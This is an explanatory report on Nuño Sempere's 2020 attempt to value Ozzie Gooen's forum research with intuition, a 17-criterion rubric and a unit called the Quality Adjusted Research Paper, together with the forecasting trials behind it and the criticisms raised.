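# Nuño Sempere's 2020 experiment in valuing one researcher's work

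## Why Sempere tried to measure the value of research

On 1 December 2020, the researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere published an attempt to quantify the value of everything another researcher, Ozzie Gooen, had written on two internet forums. He judged each post by intuition and by a rubric, a fixed list of criteria that a judge scores separately and combines into one number. He gave the results in a unit he invented, the Quality Adjusted Research Paper. Funders and researchers compare such projects all the time, mostly without numbers, and Sempere wanted to know how hard it would be to do better.

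The forums were the EA Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and the EA Forum is its main discussion site. LessWrong is a related site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Much of the movement's research is posted on these sites, where readers can vote it up or down.

### Gooen, QURI and two pieces of software

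Gooen had spent years building tools for people who make estimates, and at the end of 2015 he launched Guesstimate, a free web application. He observed in *Guesstimate* (2015) that estimates of how much good a project will do often rest on very uncertain inputs, and that people rarely work out how uncertain the final answer is. His program looks like a spreadsheet, but a cell can hold a range instead of a single number. If a user enters "5 to 20", the program takes 5 as the 5th percentile of a probability distribution and 20 as the 95th. It combines cells by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value from each, doing the arithmetic, and repeating this about 5,000 times. In Gooen's example, someone estimating the number of piano tuners in Boston gets a spread of answers and can see how wide it is.

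His other project, Foretold, was a forecasting platform. Users posted questions, forecasters answered them, and the platform scored the forecasts once the answers were known. In *Introducing Foretold.io*, Gooen (2019) stressed features that most rival tools lacked: forecasters could submit a whole probability distribution for a quantity, groups could set up private communities of questions, and users could run bots that received their own scores. The platform had $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, and Gooen invited researchers to run experiments on it.

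In 2019 Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit for this sort of work. He left the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to run QURI full-time in 2020, according to QURI's published timeline. Sempere had already done paid work for Gooen, and later spent a few years on QURI's full-time research staff. The institute stayed small, and Gooen wound down its research about seven years after founding it. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, that Guesstimate would keep running, and that Foretold, which had not worked for some time, would formally close.

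### Paying afterwards and predicting beforehand

Sempere began *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher’s work* by observing that the effective altruism (EA) community has many small research projects but little idea what each is worth. He saw two uses for better measurement.

One reason was to help funders pay for good work after it was finished. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed doing this with certificates of impact. According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* page, people who have completed something useful can sell a certificate for it, and the buyer may then claim credit for the project's effects. The buyer should pay what it would have paid to make the project happen, had it known how the project would turn out. For example, investors might finance work on a malaria vaccine in return for a share of the certificate, then sell that share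 to a philanthropist if the vaccine works. The philanthropist no longer has to guess which laboratory will succeed. But someone still has to judge what the finished project was worth, and Christiano left that to each buyer.

The other use was to forecast value before anyone does the work, so that researchers could carry out the best of many candidate projects. A project's ex ante value is what one can expect of it beforehand, and its ex post value is what it turned out to be worth. The two can differ greatly without anyone having made a mistake, since a long shot may be a good bet and still fail. Forecasters need a result to check their forecasts against, so a system for predicting value also depends on someone being able to assess it afterwards.

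Careful evaluation is slow and good evaluators are few, so *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) suggested using predictions to help them cover more work. Suppose a trusted reviewer scores research papers from 1 to 10 and has a hundred waiting. Forecasters spend a month predicting the score she would give each one. She then draws ten at random and reviews only those. Since nobody knows in advance which ten she will draw, the forecasters have reason to predict all hundred carefully, and their accuracy on the ten indicates how far to trust them on the other ninety. With so few papers to read, she can spend forty hours on each instead of four. The forecasts can also reproduce her mistakes, because forecasters are rewarded for predicting her scores. If she undervalues some kind of work, a good forecaster will learn to undervalue it too.

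An early trial on Foretold gave the idea some support. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in popular books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each, and she then spent six hours researching eight of them, chosen at random. Predictions from 19 forecasters, mostly from EA and forecasting circles, came close to her verdicts. Their average score was roughly what someone would get for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. Paid crowdworkers scored about as badly as someone who had given that event a 5% chance, though they had less time and did not know whose judgement they were predicting.

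The good forecasters cost about 20% more than Van Nostrand did, and the organisers estimated their return per unit of money and time at a little under three quarters of hers. She had also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, without their probabilities, before reaching her conclusions, which may have brought her views and theirs closer together. Still, the trial showed that a small crowd could predict a particular person's considered judgement on questions with no official answer. How much a research project is worth is also such a question, though a vaguer one.

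### Forecasting upvotes

In his first attempt, Sempere asked forecasters to predict how many upvotes a project would get on the EA Forum or LessWrong, rather than using a judge. Upvotes are easy to count and therefore easy to forecast, and he expected them to correlate fairly well with a project's impact. He wrote up the trial on 22 November 2020 as *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*.

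Sempere started with 75 ideas for projects and kept 26 that were short, promising and suited to him. After a more senior friend commented on the list, he cut it to 20. Ten forecasters made 135 predictions about these on Foretold, and bots brought the total to 246. He planned to carry out the two projects with the best forecasts, two picked at random and two of his own choosing. He ended up carrying out eight and publishing five. The other three stayed private, one because its historical research was too sensitive and two because he sent his suggestions by email.

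In most forecasting contests, participants who share useful facts help their competitors and hurt their own chances. Sempere based half of each person's reward on the information that person added to a starting forecast and the other half on the information everyone else added, so participants gained by helping others. He also gave prizes for the comments with the most upvotes. Rewards totaled $259, of which about $100 went to comments, more than he had expected. Some comments pointed him to earlier work or warned of problems. One participant went against the spirit of the exercise by entering high numbers for the projects they wanted Sempere to do, which is a danger for any system in which forecasts decide what happens next.

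For the starting forecast Sempere used bots, each of which stood for a way of looking at the question:

- The Historical Extrapolator repeated the pattern of upvotes on his own earlier posts.
- The Unrepentant Insider took a sometimes optimistic view from the inside.
- The Bent Cynic was very pessimistic; Sempere associated it with the part of himself that is depressed.
- The Unimpressed Augur foresaw middling success.
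- The Equalizer treated every number from 1 to 100 as equally likely.
- The All-Father averaged the other five.

The table compares the combined forecasts with the upvotes one month after publication.

| Project | Expected upvotes | Median forecast | Middle 50% of the forecast | Actual upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further thoughts on Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit for joint work | 56 | 51 | 33 to 74 | 31 |
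| How long past technological projects took to reach their goals | 51 | 46 | 28 to 68 | 49 |
| Accountability in international supply chains as a new cause | 40 | 34 | 15 to 57 | 22 |
| Literature that may have influenced the world | 42 | 30 | 17 to 60 | 20 |
| Review of two books on making surveys | 42 | 35 | 19 to 59 | 27 |

Every expected value was too high. The forecasts add up to 231 upvotes and the results to 149, so the forecasters overestimated the total by about 55%. The ranges were wide enough that four of the five results still fell inside the middle half of the forecast.

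Sempere also concluded that the forecasters had some ability to tell more popular projects from less popular ones. The two projects with the highest forecasts finished first and second, though in reverse order. A random guess would pick the right pair one time in ten, and the evidence is even weaker than that because it depends on how Sempere scored the project on technological timelines, which produced two posts. The post that matched the original plan got 20 upvotes. It led to a more systematic post, on how often technology advances in sudden jumps, which got 49, and Sempere used that number as the result. If he had used the 20, the timelines project, which had the second-highest forecast, would have tied for last place. With only five results, the experiment was, as Sempere said, "underpowered".

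A sixth project became Sempere's proposal for a summer research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he was one of 27 people accepted from roughly 300 applicants. He counted this in favour of his method, though he granted that the proposal was probably one factor among many. However, the forecasters had predicted the project's upvotes, not its chances with a selection committee, and he changed the project when he carried it out.

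The most accurate participant was the Bent Cynic, which beat the other bots and all ten people, including Gavin Leech, the best human forecaster. Sempere thought that a depressed outlook sees through "social fictions and sympathetic lies". He said the others may also have relied too heavily on a misleading history. The Historical Extrapolator drew on posts he had written because he thought them especially valuable, whereas he planned to draw some of the trial's projects at random from the list of 20. A commenter on the EA Forum made a similar point about the human forecasters. Few posts on original topics reach 50 upvotes, but people read and remember those posts, so they overestimate how common such scores are. This explanation seems better than Sempere's first one, because when almost everyone guesses too high, whoever guesses low will win, with or without insight into social fictions.

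The larger problem was using upvotes as the target. The supply-chain post appeared on April Fools' Day among joke proposals for new causes, and readers did not take it very seriously, though Sempere still thought the cause could absorb many millions of dollars a year. The literature project appeared only as a comment on another page, because he never posted the longer piece it was part of. In both cases, the upvote count was weak evidence of the idea's quality. A week before he published the trial, he had listed further reasons for doubt in *NunoSempere's Quick takes* (2020). Introductory material, beautifully written posts and posts by well-known authors get more upvotes. The hour of publication also matters, and some projects never lead to a post. He also thought that upvotes rise more slowly than value does. If so, a project a hundred times as valuable as another might get only a few times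 as many upvotes, and the count would obscure the differences that matter most to a funder.

To check, he took 25 random EA Forum posts from July, rated each from 1 to 10 for value, and compared his ratings with the upvotes. The R² was 0.27, so a linear fit to upvotes explained about 27% of the variation in his ratings. He was the only rater, so the figure measures agreement between the voters and one reader, and either could have been wrong about a given post.

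In hindsight, Sempere thought he should have asked forecasters to predict how a group of trusted judges would score a project on a rubric once it was complete. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps to start new charities, used a similar method, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours once had. A rubric lets judges give weight to things that voters tend to miss, such as whether a project leads to further work. He also considered other targets, including a direct comparison with a set of finished projects, and wished he had asked about value per unit of time, because a project that takes a week is a better use of time than an equally valuable one that takes a month.

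Before anyone could forecast scores for research, someone had to find out whether a judge could produce them. Gooen suggested the project. Sempere had asked several authors for permission to grade their work, and he chose Gooen, who was easy to reach, willing, and had written enough posts for a first try.

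## How the scoring worked

Sempere called each of Gooen's posts a project because a post could describe a larger piece of work, such as software, and the score was then meant to cover all of that work. Work without its own post was hard to include. Sempere gave the example of Gooen's long effort to build expertise in prediction systems and a community around the subject.

Several other authors had also agreed to let Sempere grade their work, often remarking that readers already rated their posts with upvotes. He picked Gooen largely for convenience. That is a fair reason when the aim is to try out a method, though results from one author cannot show how well the method would work on others. Many of Gooen's posts were also about prediction, which made them easier to compare than a mixture of work on topics such as farm animals and artificial intelligence.

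For each project Sempere produced one number by intuition and a second from the rubric, and then settled on a final value.

### The intuitive value and its unit

The intuitive values had to work as exchange rates, so Sempere should be willing to swap one project worth n units for k projects worth n/k units each. If he valued one post at 20 and four others at 5 each, he should not mind whether he got the one or the four. Marks out of ten don't have to meet this condition, since a reader can give one post an 8 and another a 4 without believing that the first is worth exactly two of the second. A funder choosing between one large project and several small ones needs values that work as exchange rates. However, the exchange test only checks that a judge's values are consistent with each other, so someone who overrates every theoretical post by a factor of three can pass it.

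Sempere expressed the values in a unit called the Quality Adjusted Research Paper (QARP, or Q for short). One thousandth of a QARP is an mQ. The name resembles that of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to count years of life weighted by health. He set the scale with examples, most of them well known to his readers.

| Value | Kind of work | Sempere's example |
|---|---|---|
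| 0.1 to 1 mQ | A particularly thoughtful comment on a blog post | A comment on the EA Forum |
| 10 mQ | A particularly good blog post | A post proposing coal seam fires as a cause to work on |
| 100 mQ | A fairly valuable paper | "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", on how measures fail once people aim at them |
| 1 Q | A particularly valuable paper | "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on technologies that could devastate civilisation |
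| 10 to 100 Q | A research agenda | The agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford |
| 100 to 1,000 Q or more | A bestseller on a valuable topic | *Superintelligence*; *Thinking, Fast and Slow* |
| 1,000 Q or more | A foundational paper | Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory |

Sempere said he would probably trade each example for ten of the kind before it, and vice versa. He found that having a unit made the work easier. He could compare each project with a fixed reference point instead of with every other project, when even 30 posts make 435 pairs. He could also estimate large differences in value in small steps. Hardly anyone has a sense of how many blog posts Shannon's paper is worth, but it is easier to ask whether a fairly valuable paper is worth ten good posts and work up from there.

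Errors compound with each step, though. A foundational paper is five tenfold steps above a good blog post, which makes it worth 100,000 posts. If the true ratio at every step were 20 instead of 10, it would be worth 3.2 million. (This example is not Sempere's.) The scale is therefore safest for comparing projects that are close together on it, as most blog posts are.

Sempere (2021) used the unit again, with more caution, in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*. He stood by the order of the levels, but called the claim that each is worth about ten of the one below "a work in progress". He also said that the scale suited projects aimed at the long term, and that he was measuring value within a field. A fairly valuable paper on AI alignment might be worth twenty on food security, and he left that conversion to someone else. He had ended the original experiment by saying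 something similar, that until something better came along he would settle for one unit per cause area and very uncertain exchange rates between them.

### Seventeen criteria

Next, Sempere scored each project from 0 to 4 on every item of the rubric. He had put it together quickly, partly by writing down whatever came to mind and partly by borrowing from rubrics he knew. The 17 published criteria fall roughly into five groups:

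- The problem: scale (how many people the project affects), importance (how much it matters to each of them), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how likely the project is to reach its goals).
- The quality of the work: reliability, robustness, novelty, accessibility to a motivated reader, and quality of output.
- The way the author carried it out: the time it took, and the quality of the feedback loops, meaning whether the author would notice if the project were going wrong.
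- Its effect on others: connectedness, engagement and direct applicability.
- Its effect on the author: whether it resolved a confusion of the author's own, whether it built career capital (skills, reputation and contacts useful later), and whether it suited the author.

A reliable project has conclusions that readers can trust. A robust project looks like a good idea under many different views of the world, and no plausible view makes it worthless or harmful. Connectedness covers the earlier work a project builds on, the later work it inspires, and whether it is part of a larger effort to solve a problem. Engagement counts upvotes again, along with constructive comments, but now as a small part of the score.

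Some of these criteria contribute to a project's value, while others only indicate it. Sempere drew this distinction when discussing rubrics, noting that many admiring comments do not normally make a project do more good, though they may indicate that it is doing some. The rubric mixes both kinds of criteria, which caused difficulty when he combined the scores.

Sempere admitted that several criteria fitted research badly. The tractability of theorising about the shape of prediction systems is hard to judge, because nobody knows in advance whether a line of research will lead anywhere. Hindsight does not help much, since it is unclear what chance of success to assign to a project that has already succeeded. Career capital was also a problem, because most of the posts probably built little of it individually but may have built a good deal together, which a rubric that treats each post separately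 will miss. He expected a final version of the rubric to have fewer criteria.

80,000 Hours' *How to quantify research quality?* describes an earlier scoring system that Gooen suggested and built for the organisation. Several raters scored each research post on its blog for quality, usefulness, reliability, transparency and clarity, and the site displayed the average. Sempere's design had more criteria and only one rater. Averaging over several people evens out their individual quirks, but seventeen scores from one person do this much less, because a rater who likes a post will tend to score it generously on every criterion.

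### From seventeen scores to one number

Sempere thought that the value of a project was more like a product than a sum. A project that would help a million people but has no chance of working is worth nothing, and it does not become half good because one of its two scores is high. In simplified form:

value = scale × tractability × neglectedness × …

He also suspected that he perceived these quantities logarithmically. Suppose a judge gives 1 point to a problem that affects a thousand people, 2 points for ten thousand and 3 for a hundred thousand. Each extra point then stands for a multiplication by ten, and the score is a logarithm of the number of people. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them, so the way to recover the product is to add up the scores and exponentiate the total:

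exp(log scale + log tractability + log neglectedness) = scale × tractability × neglectedness

This scheme also allows weights. If novelty matters less than the other factors, its logarithm can be halved, so the product includes the square root of novelty. A project four times as novel is then only twice as valuable.

The plan failed because the results did not match his intuitions. A calculation made for this report suggests why. With every criterion at full weight, a gap of 10 points between two projects multiplies the value by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A project can gain 10 points by scoring one point higher on ten of the 17 criteria, yet that gap would be enough to separate a good blog post from a research agenda. Smaller weights would have reduced these differences. At a weight of 0.2, the highest and lowest possible totals differ in value by nearly six orders of magnitude, about the range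 of the QARP scale. But the deeper problem may have been that many of the criteria are not factors in a product. Engagement and accessibility do not multiply the number of people a project helps, and several of the other criteria overlap.

Sempere tried other formulas and chose one that "did somewhat match" his intuitions:

value = 100 × (s/100)³

Here s is the sum of the scores. A project with a sum of 30 gets 100 × 0.027, or 2.7. A sum of 42 gives 7.4, and a sum of 60 gives 21.6. Doubling the sum makes the value eight times as large, so the formula still widens the gaps between the better projects, but much less than exponentiation does. Raising the sum from 42 to 52 nearly doubles the value.

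*An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* says that the formula is scaled so that a particularly good forum post is worth about "10 Q", but by the paper's own scale such a post is worth 10 mQ, a thousand times less. The smaller unit must be right, because Sempere reported the rubric's values for individual posts in mQ, and his 2021 table also puts an excellent blog post at about 10 mQ. To reach 10 mQ, a project needs a sum of about 46, or an average of 2.7 out of 4 on each criterion.

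If the formula sums the 17 published criteria and counts each once, the sum cannot exceed 68 and the value cannot exceed about 31 mQ, well below the value of a fairly valuable paper. This limit matters little for ordinary blog posts, but the rubric could not have produced anything close to Sempere's figure for Guesstimate, which he estimated separately at 10 Q or more. The formula also cannot return a negative number, although the robustness criterion explicitly covers harm. A judge who thinks a project did damage has to account for that by intuition.

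Cubing a sum also loses the main advantage of a product, which is that one fatal weakness is enough to give a project a very low score. A project with full marks on 16 criteria and a zero on the last still gets 26 mQ, only a sixth below the maximum. Under the original plan, a zero on a criterion with full weight would have divided the project's value by 55. A later EA Forum post, *Weighted factor models*, gives a striking example of this problem with sums. Its author compared possible careers by a weighted average of scores out of ten, and the presidency of the United States came first with 8.0, ahead of charity research with 7.75, even though the author is ineligible for the office and had given it 0 for personal fit. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, reduced the presidency to zero. Commenters on the post pointed out that when scores are multiplied, an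 error in a single one can distort the whole result. That is a good reason to prefer a milder method for a rubric full of rough guesses.

Sempere named two other ways to combine the scores. One was to add z-scores, as Charity Entrepreneurship did. A z-score is a value's distance from its group's average, measured in standard deviations. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* gives a good reason for using them. If a judge's scores for scale vary widely while those for tractability are always 4 or 5, scale will largely decide the ranking, even if the judge considers tractability more important. Converting both to z-scores removes this unintended weighting.

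But z-scores depend on which projects are on the list. *Your tools aren't perfect*, another EA Forum post, adds a fictional fourth charity to a comparison of three malaria charities and has it claim to save a life for $10. This claim is so extreme that the differences in cost-effectiveness among the other three almost vanish, and the charity that had ranked last of the three now ranks first. Scores from 0 to 4 cannot produce such a large outlier, but raw user numbers could on a list that includes Guesstimate. A more basic problem for Sempere's purpose was that summed z-scores average zero, so some projects score below zero, and it makes no sense to call a project three times as valuable as one with a negative score. The totals would have needed further conversion to pass his exchange test.

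The second option was to use quantities whose units multiply naturally. If a project has a 20% chance of giving 1,000 people half a QALY each, its expected value is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5, or 100 QALYs. The calculation needs no weights, and the result is in a meaningful unit. A commenter on *Weighted factor models* favoured this approach, calculating a separate product for each effect of a project and then adding the products together. Sempere objected that this quickly gets complicated as the number of criteria grows. It is also hard to know what number to enter for a blog post that clears up its author's confusion about forecasting.

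### Settling on a final value

In the last step, Sempere compared the two numbers for each project and chose a final one, paying most attention to projects where the two differed. He gave no rule for choosing the final number. Charity Entrepreneurship also combined its rubric with other methods, but said in advance that the rubric would generally get between a quarter and a half of the total weight.

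The experiment was the last item on Sempere's list, and his rating of it shows how the step worked. He first gave it 10 mQ by intuition, because it built on earlier work, took relatively little time and resolved some of his own confusions. The rubric gave 7.5 mQ, which corresponds to a sum of about 42. That prompted him to reconsider, and after comparing the experiment with similar posts he settled on 6 mQ, between Gooen's "What if people simply forecasted your future choices?" at 5 and "Ideas for Next Generation Prediction Technologies" at 7. The final value is lower than both earlier numbers, so it can't be an average of the two.

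Sempere defended using two methods by arguing that the rubric's values would still correlate with impact but contain different errors from his intuition, so combining them would be more accurate than using either alone. This is sound in principle, because independent errors partly cancel out, although a mistake shared by both estimates would only make the judge more confident in it. But he had picked the cubic formula because its output resembled his intuitions, so some of the agreement between the methods was automatic.

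Cubing the sums never changes their order, which limits the damage. If the rubric and Sempere's intuition ranked two posts differently, no curve of this kind could have hidden the conflict. The rubric was therefore still some evidence of which posts were better, but much weaker evidence of how many times better they were, since that depends on the shape of the curve, which he had fitted to what he already believed. The scores behind the sums were not independent either, because he gave them all after forming an overall opinion of each post. He could have tested his claim more strictly by choosing the formula on half of the posts and comparing the two methods on the other half, preferably with someone else filling in the rubric.

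## What he found and what was doubtful about it

Sempere's main conclusion was that the task was doable, since he had managed to value Gooen's projects relative to one another. This showed that one person could produce numbers that made sense to him, but not that someone else's would be similar. When six researchers later valued the same 15 documents for *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, their results varied widely.

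He also found that a few of Gooen's projects built on one another and seemed fairly valuable, while a larger number of posts had no connection to anything before or after them and seemed to have achieved little. One piece of software appeared to be worth more than everything else combined. Gooen commented on a draft and, after publication, on the EA Forum, and he raised many of the objections himself.

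### Posts that led nowhere

Many posts got very low scores, and Sempere thought some might have been valuable only because they kept Gooen motivated. In the draft he wrote that "most projects are fairly valueless". Gooen called this a bold statement for a fairly short piece of work in which Sempere had not, for example, interviewed anyone about the results. Sempere softened the sentence to say that many projects "don't seem to have brought about much value". The new wording is easier to defend because it claims only that he saw little value. Someone who doesn't ask readers will miss cases where a post changed a reader's plans without attracting a comment or a link.

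Gooen also argued that some of the small posts had been worth trying because they were experiments outside his usual subjects, each with a small chance of becoming his next main area. Suppose an author writes twenty such posts, each with a 2% chance of opening up a line of work worth 1 Q. Before the results are known, each post has an expected value of 20 mQ, twice the value of a particularly good blog post. But there is about a two in three chance that all twenty fail, in which case a judge looking back would see twenty nearly worthless posts. *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* adds in their favour that the minor posts may have taken less of Gooen's research time than one would expect from their number.

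This defence doesn't make the low scores wrong, because Sempere had set out to measure what the posts turned out to be worth. Still, if the chance is roughly 2%, Gooen should keep experimenting, even though most of the results will score badly. But nobody had estimated the chance, and without an estimate anyone could use the same argument to excuse any unsuccessful post. Sempere also blurred the distinction between a post's prospects and its results by calling his final figures estimates of "expected value", although he was judging finished work.

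Gooen valued "Can We Place Trust in Post-AGI Forecasting Evaluations?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) above both Sempere's estimate and the rubric's. Sempere said it wouldn't surprise him if Gooen was right, since Gooen had spent more time thinking about the subject.

### Work that came in series

The projects Sempere valued most usually belonged to a cluster. One cluster was about prediction systems, and a more recent one was about what Gooen called epistemic progress. Readers often showed little interest in these posts, but Gooen continued with them because he felt intuitively that they were worthwhile.

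Gooen first outlined the idea for Guesstimate in two early posts, "Graphical Assumption Modeling" and "Creating a Text Shorthand for Uncertainty". They got few upvotes, and the comments were friendly but not very informative, with much argument over minor details. Sempere also cited another author's fundraiser for a political initiative that was expected to bring in $30 million for effective charities. Readers recognised its value only after it had become a ballot initiative that doubled Zurich's development aid.

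Sempere concluded from these cases that he should trust an author's intuition slightly more and other people's opinions slightly less. He kept the change small because he had chosen both examples knowing that they had succeeded, and successful ideas have often gone through a time when few people cared about them. Learning how far to trust an author's intuition would require a list of all the ideas that authors pursued when few others were interested, including those that failed.

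It is also unclear whether continuing a line of work makes it valuable or whether researchers continue work that is already going well. If persistence creates the value, Gooen should have followed up more of his isolated posts, but if he was already persisting with the good ideas and dropping the bad ones, following up the others would have wasted his time.

Sempere said that he would give a lot of weight to connectedness, the rubric's measure of whether a project belongs to a larger effort, but the published formula gives it little. The formula counts all criteria equally, so raising a project from 0 to 4 on connectedness might raise its sum from 42 to 46 and its value from 7.4 to 9.7 mQ. Giving connectedness more weight would also disturb the scale, because a judge might have to lower the value of the post on coal seam fires, Sempere's example for the 10 mQ level. He said that the post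 did "really poorly" on connectedness, because nobody followed it up with a charity or further research.

Another cluster, on community building, was harder to evaluate. Sempere thought at least one post in it, "Current AI Safety Roles for Software Engineers", was fairly valuable.

Gooen agreed that follow-up mattered. He expected most of his work to have little value unless he or, much less probably, someone else developed it into something more accessible or useful. He connected this with his choice of neglected subjects. In a busy field, someone else would probably have had the same idea soon afterwards, so having it first may mostly take prestige from others. In a neglected field, a contribution may encourage a whole new area of research, or it may lead to nothing because nobody is interested in continuing it. So far, other people had not continued his main research. If he was right,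 the scores for his recent posts were provisional, since much of their value depended on work that nobody had yet done.

### Guesstimate against everything else

Sempere estimated that Guesstimate was worth between 10 and 100 Q, possibly more, which was more than all the other projects on the list combined. He gave about the same range to the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute. He said he was very uncertain, because his reference point was a blog post worth 10 mQ and Guesstimate was at least a thousand times as valuable.

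He calculated the figure in Guesstimate itself, multiplying his guess at the average value of a Guesstimate model by the number of models, which was then more than 17,000. A total of 10 Q implies an average of about 0.6 mQ per model, and 100 Q implies about 6 mQ. The next table extends the calculation to lower averages.

| Average value of a model | Comparable item on Sempere's scale | Total for 17,000 models |
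|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mQ | A tenth of the least valuable "particularly thoughtful" comment | 0.17 Q |
| 0.1 mQ | The least valuable "particularly thoughtful" comment | 1.7 Q |
| 0.6 mQ | A more valuable comment of that kind | 10 Q |
| 6 mQ | Sempere's whole experiment, by his own rating | 100 Q |

The upper end is hard to believe because the average model, including those people made to try out the program and then abandoned, would have to be worth as much as the study in which Sempere evaluated all of Gooen's posts. The lower end is more plausible, but it still depends on how the value is spread across the models. If only one model in a hundred was of any use, each of those 170 models would have to be worth about 60 mQ, more than half the value of a fairly valuable paper, for the total to reach 10 Q.

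Guesstimate's counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Some users would have made their estimates in another program, so for them this value includes only what they gained by using Guesstimate instead. A count of models can't measure that gain.

Guesstimate's ranking is more certain than its estimated value. Even at an average of 0.1 mQ, it would be worth 170 particularly good blog posts. Its total value would fall to 17 such posts, where an ordinary collection of writing could compete with it, only if even the bottom of Sempere's range was about sixty times too high.

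The rubric cannot be used to check Sempere's estimate for Guesstimate, the project that dominated the results, because the bottom of his range is more than 300 times the rubric's maximum of about 31 mQ. He had to rely on his guess about the models instead. The maximum comes from the published rubric, which is a tidied version of the one he used.

The comparison also favours older work. Guesstimate had been online for nearly five years, while some of the posts on epistemic progress had had little time to influence anyone. Sempere compared total values, not value per hour, so a large program had an advantage over a post that Gooen might have written in an afternoon.

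With Guesstimate removed, the forecasting platform Foretold outweighed all the other projects on the list combined. But Sempere said he would rate Gooen's wider work on building up the field above Foretold. That work had no post of its own, so it was not on the list. He suspected that the posts missed other research as well.

### Judging a colleague

Gooen suggested the project, advised Sempere on it and reviewed the draft. The evaluation ranked Foretold second but did not mention Sempere's paid work for Foretold and Gooen, which he had disclosed nine days earlier in his write-up of the upvote experiment. Sempere did thank Gooen in the evaluation for the idea and for his comments.

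Gooen asked Sempere to tell readers about the review, partly to warn them that it might have biased the work. He also asked for clearer statements of uncertainty. He later explained that he thought the claims were too strong for the amount of work behind them, and that he wasn't reacting to poor marks. Sempere printed Gooen's comments in a separate section because, if he had worked the caveats into the main text, he would have wondered whether different results would have led him to include fewer.

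Gooen expected the ratings to be too favourable. He had tried to encourage Sempere to be fair, but he was sure Sempere felt some pressure to give good grades. An evaluator has to consider that the person he rates may hold a grudge, even if that person has promised not to retaliate. Gooen also pointed out that he was advising Sempere because they shared interests, so Sempere probably thought better of this kind of research than an outsider would. The people who understand a piece of work best often like that sort of work more than others do.

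Gooen cared more about being neutral, and appearing neutral, than about getting good marks. If Sempere felt the same, he may have overcompensated by marking too harshly. Gooen still guessed that the ratings leaned positive.

As further evidence, Gooen remarked that no project had a negative score, though he was sure that at least one would deserve it if the judges could see everything. A commenter pointed out that *Expected Error, or how wrong you expect to be* had received −1. In that post Gooen had proposed "expected error" as a general name for measures of uncertainty. His example was a flower seller with two analysts who both expect revenue of $10 million, one with a range of $8 million to $12 million and the other with a range of −$50 million to $70 million. The commenter attributed the score to negative comments on the post. Such comments are weak evidence that the post did harm, though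 they may show that readers found it confused, so the correction does little to weaken Gooen's suspicion.

The bias matters more for some comparisons than for others. If Sempere overvalued all of Gooen's work by a factor of two, the ranking of Gooen's projects and the ratios between them would stay the same, but a comparison between Gooen and another researcher would be wrong by that factor. A preference for research on prediction would distort these results more, because it would raise Foretold and the prediction posts relative to the rest of the list and so help to produce the pattern that Sempere reported.

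### The authority of numbers

Gooen had often seen rubrics make readers overconfident. He described the evaluation as mostly Sempere "intuitively estimating all the parameters". He thought this could be fairly useful, but that people might treat the resulting table as more authoritative than it was. Readers also tend to overlook caveats that seem obvious to the author.

One commenter on the EA Forum worried about the effects of using such ratings to decide whom to support. Two researchers may be equally able, but one is lucky early on and gets funding, which leads to better work, better ratings and more funding. The other never gets the chance to show what they can do. Numbers would make this process look objective, and people could use them to justify a status hierarchy that owed much to chance. Gooen was more hopeful. He had told Sempere privately that better evaluation might allow a community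 to give status more directly to those who did the more valuable work. Sempere added that someone still had to make the case for this.

Sempere agreed with the commenter that feedback loops could be a problem, at least for forecasting systems, and suggested occasionally trying projects that one expects to fail. This would test the ratings, because a funder who supports only highly rated projects never finds out which of the others would have succeeded. He also doubted that formal evaluation was worse than informal evaluation, since it could identify good work by people of low status, who might then get more support.

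Another participant argued that the rubric should limit the problem because most of its criteria concern the project and not the person. The first commenter reread the criteria and accepted that they might help if judges applied them carefully. They probably would help with qualities such as novelty and reliability. But an unknown author with one good post would lose points on engagement and connectedness. Engagement includes upvotes, which Sempere himself thought well-known authors get more easily, and connectedness favours people who are able to pursue an idea for years.

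### Suggested improvements

Gooen thought a decent picture would require evidence beyond the evaluator's own judgement, such as a survey of people who might have followed a post's advice or a search of conversations with Guesstimate users. Since this takes a lot of work, a commenter suggested doing it for a random subset of posts. The commenter had recently joined the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and gave as a model its interviews with leaders of EA organisations about which of its work had helped them and which had not. Several organisations already had data of this kind, so a judge could rate their work by intuition and then compare the ratings with what users had said.

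A random subset would be a good check on the ordinary posts, but it could easily leave out Guesstimate, where an error matters far more than all the errors on minor posts combined. It would be better to always investigate the few largest projects and sample the rest at random.

Another commenter proposed asking how much a judge would pay for each project, a question the commenter's own research team had found useful. The answer depends on whose money it is. One participant would pay the least from the budget of EA Funds, a relatively small grantmaker, more from that of Open Philanthropy, a larger one, and the most from the US government's. The price may also change when the research hasn't, because a fund may be short of money one year and have too much the next. The question may make a judge's intuitions clearer, but it probably won't help if those intuitions are wrong.

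Another request was to let judges enter probability distributions instead of single numbers, which would distinguish a confident estimate of 6 mQ from one that could easily be 1 or 30. This would be most useful with only a few judges, when the spread of their answers is a poor guide to how uncertain the values are. A commenter also wanted to enter scale in natural units, such as "20000 QALYs" or a number of chicken lives, and have the program use them to calculate the result. No convenient software existed yet for either idea.

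### What it was worth to Gooen

Gooen was reluctant to change his mind much based on the evaluation. He had been very uncertain about how useful his projects were, and he remained so. Even so, he said he would have paid around $1,000 for such a report, and probably at least $10,000 if he were sure that it was "fairly correct". He thought the main benefit might come from discussing it with the people who did the rating, which had not yet happened.

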